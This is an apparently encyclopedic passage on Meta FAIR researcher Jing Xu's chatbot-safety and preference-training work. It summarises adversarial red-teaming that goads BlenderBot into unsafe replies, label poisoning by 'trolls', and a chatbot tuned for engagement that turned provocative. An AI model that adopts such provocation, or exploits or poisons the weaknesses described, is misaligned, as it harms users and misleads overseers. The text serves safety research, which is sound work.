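# Jing Xu: chatbot safety and preference training at Meta FAIR

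## Jing Xu's career and collaborators

Jing Xu is a machine learning researcher in New York at FAIR, the fundamental AI research group of Meta, formerly Facebook. Xu's earlier papers are about open-domain chatbots, programs that chat about any subject, and how to keep them from giving offensive or harmful replies when users provoke them. Xu was first author of a 2020 study on that problem, "Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots". The later papers are about training language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, from judgments about which of their answers are good. People supplied those judgments at first, but the models supply them in much of the work since 2024. Xu did almost all of this research with colleagues, so its findings and opinions are those of each paper's authors as a group.

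### From school choice to Facebook

According to a personal homepage, Xu earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Nanjing University in 2013 and a doctorate in applied mathematics from the University of Pennsylvania in May 2018, specializing in game theory under Rakesh Vohra.

Xu's dissertation, *Essays In Two-Sided Markets With Intermediaries* (2018), is about markets in which a third party brings two sides together. One chapter covers deferred acceptance, a procedure that Boston, New York and other American cities use to assign pupils to public schools. Each pupil applies to a favourite school. The school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, local residents first, and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. This repeats until no one is rejected. Where a town sends children to the nearest school, the families with the most to gain from a good one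 (in Xu's model, wealthier families or those with abler children) settle in the best districts. Xu showed that deferred acceptance can break this pattern. In an example with three districts, the best district has more than nine times as many resident pupils as school places, and those who lose the lottery end up in the worst school in town. The families with the most to gain therefore buy houses in the second-best district, where every resident child is sure of a place.

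On the homepage Xu draws no connection between this work and the research on language models, and any link would be guesswork.

Xu next appears publicly as one of twelve co-authors on *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, April 2020), the first paper on BlenderBot, Facebook's series of open-domain chatbots. They gave Facebook AI Research as their affiliation, so Xu most likely joined between May 2018 and April 2020. The exact date and job title are not public. The homepage uses "Researcher", which may be a description rather than a grade.

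Some of Xu's early work was on ParlAI, Facebook's toolkit for training and testing dialogue models, and Xu is one of its fourteen listed maintainers. ParlAI connects to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where researchers hire people for small online tasks, which makes it easier to collect conversations and have people rate chatbots. ParlAI's *BlenderBot 2.0* also credits Xu as a contributor to the second BlenderBot chatbot, which added long-term memory and internet search.

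Xu's homepage is undated, but two of the papers on it are labelled with a 2026 conference, and it still lists FAIR as Xu's affiliation. The latest dated sign of activity is the 11 November 2026 revision of *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on teaching models safety and reasoning earlier in their training. Xu is one of its fourteen authors. An author list is weak evidence of employment, because people stay on a paper's revisions after they change jobs, but neither source points to a move in 2026.

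### Co-authors and credit

Jing Xu is a common name. The computer science bibliography dblp distinguishes at least fourteen researchers who have it, and other databases mix them up. CSAuthors, on its page *Jing Xu*, merges the FAIR papers with those of a University of Massachusetts Lowell graduate who worked on smartphone overuse and gesture controls for televisions. The page *Jing Xu* in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, has only three of the FAIR papers. The safest guide is Xu's own list, *Selected Publications*, which has 24 papers from 2020 to 2025. The best way to check a paper that isn't on the list is to look at its co-authors. For example, Jason Weston, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and Ping Yu co-wrote the 2026 paper by Tan and colleagues and also appear as co-authors on the list.

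A count of the list shows how far the circle changed after 2023:

| Co-author | 2020–2023 (13 papers) | 2024–2025 (11 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Weston | 11 | 11 |
| Y-Lan Boureau | 7 | 0 |
| Da Ju | 5 | 0 |
| Emily Dinan | 4 | 0 |
| Sainbayar Sukhbaatar | 3 | 6 |
| Weizhe Yuan | 0 | 8 |
| Ping Yu | 0 | 6 |

Boureau, Ju and Dinan all worked on the 2020 safety study, but they drop off the list of co-authors as the papers shift from chatbots to general training methods. Weston appears throughout, on 22 of the 24 papers. Meta AI's staff profile, *Jason Weston*, describes him as a research scientist in New York and a visiting professor at New York University. Ping Yu writes of working in Weston's research group at FAIR. Xu makes no such statement, though the shared papers suggest a close tie to Weston.

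Xu's place in the author lists changed as well. In machine learning, the first author has usually done the largest share of the work, and the last has often supervised it. Xu is first author of six papers on the list, all from 2020 to 2023, including the safety study and the 2023 paper on Pairwise Cringe Loss, a method of training on preferences. On BlenderBot 3, the 2022 chatbot that Meta opened to the public, Xu is one of four equal first authors. Xu is last author of five papers, four of them from 2024 and 2025, and shares the position with Ping Yu on one of those four. On the remaining twelve, Xu is listed somewhere in between, such as sixth of seven on *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). This pattern is consistent with a move from running projects to guiding them, though author order alone cannot establish who did what. Xu clearly led much of the chatbot research, but others led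 the projects behind some of the best-known later results.

Xu's public views on chatbot safety, and on AI more widely, are available only through joint papers. The homepage has one sentence on research interests, which names "self-training and alignment algorithms in general" (alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend), and it lists no talks, interviews or essays. Xu's only long text as sole author is the dissertation, which is not about AI.

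### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the first BlenderBot

The chatbot research rests on a two-stage way of training, and the first BlenderBot is a good example of it. A chatbot of this type is a neural network: a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together compute how probable each possible next piece of text is. The pieces, or tokens, are words and parts of words. For training, engineers take a conversation *x* and the reply *y* that a person really wrote to it, and adjust the parameters to reduce the quantity

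L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the network gave to token *t* of the human reply, given the conversation and the reply's earlier tokens. L is small when the network gave high probabilities to the words the person chose. The formula rewards imitation, whether or not the reply is true or decent, so the choice of examples determines much of how the chatbot will talk.

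Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which uses as much text as possible. Roller and colleagues used 1.5 billion Reddit comments and trained the network to produce each comment from the thread above it. They removed comments by known bots, comments with links, very long comments and several other kinds. They did not filter specifically for offensive language, but they did remove comments that users or moderators had deleted, which may have excluded some of it.

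Fine-tuning continues the same training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set. The team used four collections of conversations between paid workers, totaling about 460,000 utterances. In ConvAI2, two strangers play short written personas and get to know each other. Empathetic Dialogues pairs a person who describes an emotional situation with a sympathetic listener. In Wizard of Wikipedia, one speaker draws on encyclopedia articles to discuss a topic in depth. Blended Skill Talk mixes the three. The workers had explicit instructions to avoid toxic or biased language.

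The network gives only probabilities, and a search procedure has to turn them into a reply. BlenderBot used beam search, which builds several candidate replies at once, token by token, and keeps the most probable. With no minimum length, this produced short, dull replies that averaged 9.5 tokens. Roller and colleagues then set a minimum of 20 tokens. In a test on conversations that the chatbot held with itself, human judges preferred the version with longer replies by 83% to 17%.

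The team built three sizes, with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters, and released the models and code. For the main evaluation, paid workers chatted with each version for at least 14 turns, starting from "Hi!". Other workers then compared two complete conversations side by side and chose the speaker they would rather talk to at length. The 2.7-billion version won 75% of these comparisons against Meena, a Google chatbot of similar size. Without fine-tuning, the same network won only 53%, so fine-tuning on small collections of worker conversations made a large difference. Size mattered less. Facebook AI's *A state-of-the-art open source chatbot* (2020) presented the 9.4-billion version as the largest open-domain chatbot ever built, but judges preferred the 2.7-billion version in 56% of direct comparisons between the two.

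Judges preferred conversations with the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot to conversations between two people 49% of the time. Roller and colleagues warned against treating this as near-human ability, for convincing reasons. Brief chats between strangers rarely go deep enough to expose a chatbot's weaknesses. In 100 conversations, BlenderBot used the phrase "do you have" 110 times, compared with 6 times in a similar amount of human conversation. It could process only the last 128 tokens of a conversation, and the researchers could easily lead it into factual errors.

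They also measured how often the smallest version of the chatbot gave offensive replies, using a safety classifier, a model that labels messages safe or unsafe. On Reddit threads, the classifier flagged 17.8% of replies from the model that had only been pretrained, close to the 18.5% it flagged among real human replies. Fine-tuning on polite examples cut the model's rate to 9.5%. In the friendlier getting-to-know-you chats of ConvAI2, the rate fell from 12.1% to 1.6%, so the fine-tuned model's replies were about six times as likely to be flagged on Reddit threads as in those chats.

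Those rates come from a classifier, which makes mistakes, and from ordinary conversations in which nobody was trying to cause trouble. The comparisons with Meena were an even easier test, because the team discarded any chat in which the classifier flagged the human's messages. Roller and colleagues wrote that cleaner training data would not be enough, because such models tend to copy the text they are given, and an abusive user could still provoke an abusive reply. Their paper includes no test with people who were trying to provoke one.

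## Experiments on chatbot safety with hostile users

Later in 2020, in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues tried to make the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot safe with users who deliberately provoke it. A chatbot that learns by imitating online conversations also learns the abuse in them, but one that answers every message with "I don't know how to respond" is useless for conversation, even though it never offends anyone. The team therefore scored each system on both safety and how much people wanted to keep talking to it.

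Xu and colleagues, like Roller and colleagues before them, doubted that removing abuse from the training text would be enough, because people are often hostile to chatbots. A model trained without examples of abuse has not learned how to respond to it, and may agree with an abusive user. Earlier studies suggested that one in ten conversations with a chatbot may contain unprovoked abuse, and that people swore almost 30 times as much at the chatbot Cleverbot as at another person. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay less than a day after launch because it posted racist and sexist tweets.

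### Paid adversaries

Dinan, Weston and others had earlier paid people to write offensive messages that a safety classifier would miss, but no chatbot took part. Xu and colleagues moved the attack into live conversations with a chatbot and called the method Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD).

A Mechanical Turk worker starts a conversation with a chatbot and, while chatting naturally, tries to goad it into an unsafe reply. The conversation lasts 14 turns, about seven messages from each side. After every reply, the worker estimates how many people would find it unsafe: almost nobody, under 10%, under half, or at least half. At least three other workers, who have passed a short test, then label every message. A chatbot's message counts as unsafe if the first worker chose the highest category, or if at least half of all its raters called it unsafe. The first worker's rating gets extra weight because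 people in a conversation usually follow it more closely than people who only read it.

The team collected 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and chatbots wrote a third of those. In 79% of the conversations, the worker got at least one unsafe reply. Agreement between raters on whether a message was offensive was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is normal for research on offensive language, but different raters would have labelled a fair number of the messages differently, so the labels are less reliable than these counts suggest.

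Workers often began with profanity, which existing classifiers catch easily. The team then rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive topics. Under the new instructions, workers wrote fewer offensive messages but drew more unsafe replies. The odds of an unsafe reply rose by about a fifth according to the other raters' labels and doubled according to the workers' own. Even so, across the whole collection, chatbots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and 12.9% of safe ones. That comparison combines chatbots with and without filters, and its offensive messages include hate speech and veiled insults as well as profanity.

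The odds of an unsafe reply also rose by about 15% with each further message in a conversation, probably because workers were learning that chatbot's weak spots. A short test will therefore make a chatbot look safer than it would be against a persistent user. Some newer tests run much longer. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated hostile user and an assistant take turns until the conversation is 101 messages long, and an automatic judge rates every answer. Simulating the user allows far longer conversations than most paid workers would tolerate, but it loses the human inventiveness that BAD was designed to capture.

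### Two-stage and baked-in safety

A two-stage model adds a safety classifier to the chatbot. The classifier checks the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply. If it flags either, the system instead sends the prepared reply "Hey do you want to talk about something else?", followed by a topic picked at random from 1,087 harmless ones. The conversation then continues as normal.

The BAD conversations proved most useful for training the classifier on which the chatbot's safety depends. Xu and colleagues trained one classifier on them together with older collections of offensive messages. They scored it by F1, which is high only if a classifier catches most unsafe messages and raises few false alarms. On unseen BAD conversations, it scored 80.8 out of 100, while the best classifier without BAD training scored 61.5. Some of that advantage must come from the close match between its training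 and test data. A version given only single messages still scored 78.3, so most of the improvement came from the adversarial examples rather than the conversational context.

Anyone who downloads an open-source two-stage model can remove its safety classifier, and running a classifier alongside the chatbot takes more computing power. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried to build safety into the chatbot itself, which they called "baking it in".

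In one training example, someone writes "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" and the original reply is "I accept that I hate you too." Filtering would delete the whole example, while baking in keeps the first message and replaces the reply with an offer to talk about something else, in this case the American retailer Party City. A safety classifier picks out the examples to change. Training then proceeds as usual and makes the harmless reply probable after the hostile message. The chatbot doesn't need the classifier after training.

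The engineers also have to choose how often to use the altered examples in training. At one setting, the chatbot changed the subject in response to 29.3% of Reddit threads, and an automatic classifier flagged 3.3% of its replies. When the team tripled the weight on altered examples, the chatbot changed the subject in response to 66.1% of threads, and the classifier flagged 0.9% of its replies. In friendly getting-to-know-you chats, it almost never changed the subject at either setting.

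Tests on smaller models, with 400 million parameters, supported the case against relying on filtering alone. After fine-tuning, the classifier flagged 6.8% of the filtered model's replies to Reddit threads, compared with 0.2% for the best baked-in model. When the team baked safety into pretraining alone, the rate was 0.05%, but it rose to 13.2% after they fine-tuned the model on ordinary, polite conversations. It fell again only when they included the altered examples in fine-tuning as well.

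### Results on 180 hostile conversations

For the main test, each system wrote the next reply in 180 BAD conversations that the team had kept out of training. Three people judged every reply, and the OK rate is the share they judged safe. A separate test on friendly conversations compared systems side by side with plain BlenderBot, using the same method as the first BlenderBot study.

| System | OK rate | Preferred to plain BlenderBot |
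|---|---|---|
| Plain BlenderBot | 55.0% | – |
| With an ordinary safety classifier | 87.2% | 45% |
| With the BAD-trained classifier | 94.4% | 47% |
| With the BAD-trained classifier and a topic filter | 96.6% | 51% |
| Baked-in safety, two fine-tuned versions | 75.6% and 78.3% | 46% and 49% |

The topic filter steers the chatbot away from politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships. When the filter was used without a safety classifier, people found the chatbot more engaging than plain BlenderBot only 37% of the time, though neither this nor any other preference in the table differs significantly from an even split. Xu and colleagues concluded that a chatbot can be both safe and engaging.

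The evidence for that is good for polite users. In the friendly conversations, the system with the BAD-trained classifier changed the subject in only 0.3% of its replies, so people were mostly judging plain BlenderBot. The test can't show how the system would seem to someone who wants to discuss a difficult subject but keeps getting a random topic. In one hostile conversation, the system suggested talking about Cheetos after a user wrote about stealing from people in the park.

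Baked-in safety did somewhat better than it appears in the table, because the two baked-in models were trained using ordinary classifiers rather than the BAD-trained one. Their OK rates were 75.6% and 78.3%, compared with 87.2% and 83.9% for two-stage models using the same classifiers. These differences are much smaller than the difference from the 94.4% achieved by the two-stage model with the BAD-trained classifier. Xu and colleagues reported no model with the BAD-trained classifier baked in.

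In 180 conversations, the best systems differed by only a few failures. An OK rate of 96.6% means about six failures, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 93% to 98.5%. Without the topic filter there were about ten failures, and the difference of four could easily be chance. The ordinary classifier let through about 23, which is stronger evidence that BAD training helps. Plain BlenderBot failed about 81 times, so the improvement over it is clear.

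The choice of conversations also favoured the winners. The conversations came from attacks on six chatbots, 30 from each. The six included plain BlenderBot, the system with the ordinary classifier and both fine-tuned baked-in models, so each of these faced some attacks that a person had adapted to its weaknesses. The six did not include either system with the BAD-trained classifier. An attacker who could watch such a system's replies and try again would probably have done better, given how much workers improved during a conversation. The system could fail even on an inoffensive question. When a user asked about its least favourite country, it replied that it lived in the United States and hated it there.

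*Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021) is a shorter version of the study, presented at NAACL, a conference on language processing. It leaves out the topic filter, so its best OK rate is 94.4%. It also adds a test with 180 messages from a collection of toxic Wikipedia comments, which were not written to trap a chatbot. Plain BlenderBot replied safely to 67.8% of them, the two-stage models to about 98%, and the baked-in models to between 99.4% and 100%. The baked-in models' lead over the two-stage models is at most four replies. The baked-in models failed on more than a fifth of the BAD conversations, so they handled open abuse much better than they handled people deliberately looking for a way around them.

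### The authors' views on safety and release

Xu and colleagues asked, but did not answer, whether a failure rate of 3.4% under attack would be acceptable in a public chatbot. They thought perfect safety would require a deep understanding of language and called it "AI-complete", meaning that nobody is likely to achieve it until AI itself is solved.

They also wrote that what counts as safe depends on the culture and the person in the conversation. All their raters were English speakers in the United States, and a label based on agreement can miss something that offends only a minority. Later researchers have collected more varied judgments. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human behaviour, includes a set of 990 hostile conversations with chatbots. The 173 raters came from the United States and India, and each question has an average of 72 answers, so researchers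 can study how raters disagree.

Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the use of BAD beyond English and the United States in a contest described in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*. They translated BAD and two other collections into seven languages and asked teams to build classifiers for unsafe replies. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random unsafe reply above a random safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best entry scored 0.96 across languages, but 0.48 on replies that might violate local customs or laws.

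This fits the warning about culture, but it is weak evidence about BAD in particular. Only two teams took part. One apparently trained on the supplied data and the other relied on a written prompt, and their cultural scores were almost identical. The organizers' baseline, an existing safety model, scored only 0.51. The organizers used GPT-4o to label the cultural test, and only one person checked its labels, so labeling errors may account for some of the failure.

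Xu and colleagues acknowledged that releasing models that can produce abuse worries people, even when the purpose is research. They believed that fixing such models would take reproducible work by many groups, which requires open code and models, so they published the BAD data and some of their models. Their results are in some tension with this view, because the two-stage model was their safest system under attack but has the safeguard that is easiest to remove after release. This makes their interest in baked-in safety understandable, even though it scored lower.

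Changing the subject made sense for a chatbot whose only purpose was conversation. Today's assistants usually have a task to finish, and they handle abuse in very different ways. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models harmless tasks while a scripted user became steadily more insulting over five messages. By the last message, Gemini 3.1 Pro had ended half of its 48 conversations. Claude Fable 5 never ended one, but it stepped back in 42 of its 48, always offering to help later, and did some work on the task in only seven. Grok 4.5 kept working in 44. Other language models assigned these labels, and human coders agreed with them more closely on endings than on milder withdrawals. A safety score like the OK rate would miss most of these differences, because it would count both a polite exit and a finished task as safe.

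### Safety in pretraining

Xu returned to safety in 2026, co-writing *Self-Improving Pretraining*, now titled *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*. In it, Tan and colleagues argue that developers add safety too late, after pretraining has already shaped much of a model's behaviour. They propose using a stronger, fully trained model to supervise pretraining.

They split each piece of training text into an opening and the 128 tokens that follow it. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to reproduce those tokens, whatever they contain. In the new method, the stronger model can act as a rewriter and as a judge. As a rewriter, it turns an unsafe continuation into a safe one and copies safe continuations unchanged. It leaves the opening alone, so the model in training is still exposed to unsafe contexts. As a judge, it compares the original continuation, the rewrite, and new attempts by the model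 in training. The main experiments then use DPO, a method of training on pairs of better and worse responses, with the preferred continuation as the better response and a rejected one as the worse.

For the main safety experiment, the team used its method to continue pretraining a Llama model with 1.4 billion parameters for 2,000 steps on RedPajama, a text collection that includes unsafe material. The model's average score on five safety tests rose from 76.9 to 91.1, a relative gain of 18.5%, while ordinary training on the same data lowered the score slightly, to 75.5. The gains varied by test. When the model continued unsafe RedPajama text, its score rose from 68.0 to 93.4, but on a set of unsafe prompts called XSTest it rose only from 39.5 to 49.0.

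The judge in the 91.1 run chose among the original text and 16 attempts by the model, with no rewrites. Adding rewrites to the candidates gave a slightly lower score of 88.9. Rewrites helped more with models trained from scratch, whose own early attempts are poor. Training one such model to imitate the rewrites raised its safety score from 85.2 to 96.7, and the best version with a judge reached 97.5.

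Safety scores alone can be misleading, as they would be for a chatbot that always evades. One model, trained on its own continuations without a judge, scored 99.5 on safety, the highest of all, even though it had collapsed into producing meaningless strings of words and symbols. The main safety run avoided this failure. A judge model chose its continuations of ordinary text over those of the original Llama 73.6% of the time. But a language model also scored the safety tests, whereas people had judged the replies in the main test of 2020.

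Tan and colleagues cite "Xu et al., 2020", presumably the *Recipes* study, for the point that filtering leaves a model unable to handle unsafe input. Their method also seems to resemble baked-in safety, though this is an inference from comparing the two. Both keep the hostile context and change what the model learns to write next. Baked-in safety teaches the model to give much the same answer to every hostile message, whereas Tan and colleagues' rewrites can fit the context, and their use of a judge lets the model learn from its own better attempts.

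The 2020 tests also suggest that the newer method's safety gains could fade with further training. In those tests, a small model lost most of the safety it had gained from pretraining once the team fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations. The 2026 safety scores were measured right after pretraining, so they don't show how much of the gain would survive the later training that every commercial assistant goes through.

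Tan and colleagues do not think a model should always produce safe text, since a film script, for example, may need a villain's dialogue. They suggest training on both safe and unsafe text, with a control that switches between them, and believe this may be better than completely removing the model's ability to produce unsafe text.

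## Learning from the users of deployed chatbots

The people who attacked chatbots in the 2020 study were paid workers following instructions. Members of the public choose their own subjects and ways of causing trouble, so a public chatbot can fail in ways that paid testers never uncover. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) measured the difference for BlenderBot 3, which Meta opened to the public in August 2022. Its safety classifier had an F1 score of 80.5 out of 100 on BAD conversations, which were part of its training, but only 51.4 on conversations with the public. Some of that drop occurred because the classifier was already running on the site, so any unsafe reply that reached a user was one it had missed. A new version, also trained on labelled messages from the site, scored 98.4 on them.

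Data from public use has its own weaknesses. Users choose whether to take part, so they may be unusual people or in an unusual mood. Most never rate a reply, and some give false ratings on purpose. Much of Xu's work in 2022 and 2023 was about getting useful training data despite these problems.

### BlenderBot 3 in public

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot whose largest version has 175 billion parameters, about 65 times as many as the BlenderBot in the 2020 safety study. The team made this version by fine-tuning OPT-175B, a language model that Meta had already released.

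Before each reply, the model decides whether to search the internet and whether to consult its long-term memory. For a search, it writes a query, the search engine Mojeek returns documents, and the model copies a relevant passage to base its reply on. The memory is a set of short notes. If a user writes "Yes, it's all true, my cat is black!", the model might store "I have a black cat."

BlenderBot 2 used baked-in safety, but the team went back to a two-stage model for BlenderBot 3 because their tests suggested that this was safer and kept the conversation engaging. A keyword list backed up the safety classifier, and the chatbot had prepared answers about self-harm and medical subjects.

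Users could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beside each reply. After a thumbs down they could choose a reason, such as "off topic" or "rude", and the chatbot apologized and sometimes asked what it could have done better. The site was open to adults in the United States who agreed that Meta could release their conversations, though they could opt out of sharing any particular one. Meta planned to retrain the chatbot later, in large batches, rather than have it learn during conversations.

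Earlier chatbots often responded badly to criticism. When someone objected that it was sexist to say women belong in the kitchen, the first BlenderBot replied that it was biological. To train chatbots to respond better, Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021), in *SaFeRDialogues*, collected 7,881 short dialogues in which a speaker says something unsafe, hears an objection and accepts it politely. Fine-tuning on these dialogues made the first BlenderBot apologize after about 90% of such objections, up from 19%. But the chatbot didn't learn from the objections, so it could promise to reflect on a remark and then repeat it. It also apologized when a user said it was sexist that women once could not vote. BlenderBot 3's training data later included these dialogues.

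In a small trial before the launch, users flagged about 15 of the largest version's 9,197 replies (0.16%) as rude or inappropriate. Four days after the launch, Meta AI (2022) added a note to its announcement from Joelle Pineau, who ran fundamental AI research at Meta. Pineau called some of the chatbot's offensive replies "painful to see" but argued that robust chatbots need public demonstrations of this kind. Pineau also noted that users had to agree not to provoke offensive statements intentionally. By the time of the note, the site had collected 70,000 conversations. A quarter of participants gave feedback, covering 260,000 replies, and flagged 0.11% as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic.

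Those flag rates are a poor estimate of how often BlenderBot 3 was offensive. In the larger set of conversations Xu and colleagues analysed, users flagged about 0.1% of replies as inappropriate, while paid workers who read a sample judged 1.1% to be inappropriate. The users' flags were also unreliable, since workers judged 46% of the replies flagged as inappropriate to be good.

Publicity also changed who used the chatbot. The trial before the launch had drawn far fewer hostile conversations, but after news articles and social media posts about the chatbot, many users wanted to talk about divisive politics, or about Facebook, Meta and its chief executive. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cutoff they admitted was fairly arbitrary. Just over a quarter of 227,637 conversations were adversarial by this definition.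 Workers judged 2.4% of the chatbot's replies in these conversations inappropriate, four times the 0.6% in the others, so the same chatbot could look safer when its users were friendlier.

### Turning feedback into training data

Shortly before the launch, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) compared several kinds of feedback in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*. Despite the title, the users were Mechanical Turk workers. The workers proposed 1,108 tasks, such as finding child-friendly resorts in the Bahamas, and then tried to complete them with chatbots that could search the internet.

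The workers marked every reply good or bad. If a reply was bad, they explained the problem in their own words and identified the step that had failed. They then corrected that step by writing a better search query, selecting the relevant part of the search results or writing a better reply. The conversation continued as though the chatbot had got that step right, which kept a weak chatbot from getting stuck. The team collected more than 210,000 messages this way.

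Corrections are the easiest feedback to use. A better reply takes the place of the human reply in ordinary fine-tuning, and a better query is used to train the step that writes queries. A complaint is harder to use because it is not an example of a good reply. The team trained the model to predict the complaint itself, with a special marker to separate it from normal conversation.

Labels that mark replies as good or bad can be used to train a reward model, which scores several candidate replies so that the system can send the best one. They can also be used to train Director, which gives the chatbot a second output that estimates whether each possible next token belongs in a good reply. Director combines this estimate with the usual next-token probabilities as it generates the reply.

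The team applied these methods to BlenderBot 2 and to SeeKeR, a newer Meta chatbot that handles searching and replying as separate steps. New conversations with workers gave these shares of good replies:

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Written complaints | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Good/bad labels, best of several candidates | 36.1% | 53.7% |
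| Good/bad labels, Director | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to each step | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections to each step and good/bad labels, Director | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Corrections to each step were the most useful single kind of feedback, but they also take users the most effort. With SeeKeR, using good/bad labels with Director worked better than using fully corrected replies, which is encouraging because a label takes only a click. But the workers had labelled every reply, which members of the public don't do.

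In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), on which Xu is joint last author, Shi, Dinan and colleagues report that users of the public BlenderBot 3 rated only 5–6% of its messages. The researchers tried to infer the missing ratings from users' next messages. On the workers' conversations, a classifier distinguished satisfied from dissatisfied users with about 95% accuracy when it could use the next message, and 75% when it couldn't. The gain was smaller on public conversations, where its F1 score rose from 65 to 71, probably because the public often doesn't explain what went wrong. A second model used the complaints to rewrite bad replies, and adding these rewrites to the training data improved the chatbot.

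BlenderBot 3 was trained on the workers' step-by-step corrections, even though these came from conversations with much smaller chatbots. It gave good replies 64.8% of the time on the same kind of task, compared with 43.0% for OPT-175B with a few examples in its prompt. BlenderBot 3 was also trained on many other collections of conversations, so the difference can't be attributed to the corrections alone.

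### Helpers and trolls

People can deliberately damage a chatbot that learns from the public. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) measured this damage with simulated users. They took real messages from an earlier safety study, assigned about ten to each user and trained a safety classifier on 200 of them. "Helpers" labelled their messages correctly, while "trolls" gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

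With helpers alone, the classifier made errors on 4% of test messages. When half the users were trolls, the error rate rose to 31%.

To find false labels, the team divided the messages into groups. For each group, it trained a model on the other groups and compared the model's predictions with the users' labels. Deleting every label that disagreed with the model cut the error rate to 19%. Trolls disagree with the model more often than honest users do, so the best method removed all the data from users who disagreed too often, then removed the individual suspicious labels of everyone else. This brought the error rate down to 12%. With perfect knowledge of which labels were false, it would have been 8%.

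The method failed against one kind of user, the "gaslight troll", who writes only subtly unsafe messages and labels them all safe. The error rate was 28% with the method, compared with 21% with no filtering. The training data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind, which may be why the model could not detect the false labels. Ju and colleagues considered such users a realistic threat.

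They also tried the idea on 527 messages from 81 public conversations with BlenderBot 3. Scoring each message together with the same user's other messages identified bad messages better than scoring it alone. This supports the view that trolls are repeat offenders, but the test only covered spotting bad messages, and the public's false ratings may be harder to catch.

### BlenderBot 3x

The retrained chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, followed in 2023. By then Xu and colleagues had collected more than 353,000 conversations from users who agreed to share them, containing 6.2 million messages, along with 155,000 pieces of feedback. They released about 5.9 million of the messages after taking steps to remove identifying details, and included paid workers' ratings of about 23,000 messages. The release was unusual because the companies behind commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT kept their conversations private.

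The team first trained a reward model to predict whether workers would call a reply good. Trained on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the public, the model was right 80.7% of the time. Its accuracy was 88.8% with only 22,928 ratings from workers, and 89.2% with both sets combined after the least reliable users were removed. The public's free ratings were a reasonable substitute for paid ones but added very little to them.

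The reward model could then label millions of replies that nobody had rated. Xu and colleagues trained the chatbot to imitate the good replies and used an objective called the Cringe Loss to make the bad ones less probable. They repeated the process for three rounds. In trials on a version with 3 billion parameters, training directly on the public's thumbs up and down, without a reward model, brought little improvement.

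Workers judged 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, and 0.4% inappropriate, down from 1.3%. The improvement in quality is convincing. The safety result is weaker, because the test used only 213 conversations, a small sample for such rare failures, and the team had chosen conversations that were safe up to that point. Over 957 conversations, public users also gave a thumbs up to more of BlenderBot 3x's replies (3.47%, up from 2.12%) and a thumbs down to fewer (1.40%, down from 1.63%), though they flagged slightly more as nonsensical.

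The results for hostile conversations come from the 3-billion-parameter version. In the most hostile group, the original model gave safe replies 64.2% of the time, and training with the reward model lowered this to 59.8%. The team then returned to baked-in safety and improved it by training the model to change the subject after an unsafe message while naming the topic it was avoiding. They also used the Cringe Loss to discourage the same evasion in harmless conversations. Safe replies rose to 99.6%, with no loss in the reward model's score for general quality. But the safety classifier that scored these replies had also picked the unsafe examples for training, so human raters might have found more failures. Xu and colleagues do not include this step when they describe training the full-size model, so the 99.6% should not be credited to BlenderBot 3x.

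### When longer conversations are the goal

Users who never rate a chatbot's replies still react to them by leaving, writing more, or sounding pleased. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used the released BlenderBot conversations to test whether such reactions could replace ratings. Xu is not an author but is thanked in the acknowledgements for discussions. The team trained classifiers to predict the user's reaction to a reply. The chatbot then produced 20 candidate replies, and the system chose the one with the best predicted reaction.

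When the goal was to get any reply from the user, the share of the chatbot's messages that were controversial rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share that were unfriendly rose from 9% to 12.5%. Pang and colleagues suggested that provoking users may be a good way to get another message from them. Raters did not prefer these messages to the original chatbot's.

Other goals worked better. Raters preferred a version that chose replies likely to draw an answer of at least 20 words over the original by 12 points, though 12.5% of its replies were still unfriendly. They preferred a version that chose replies likely to draw a joyful answer by 9.5 points, and only 8.5% of its replies were controversial and 6% unfriendly. Joy looks like the better target, although a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects that people want to discuss. Pang and colleagues never put the new versions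 online, so it's unclear whether any of them would have kept real users talking for longer.

### Training on stored conversations

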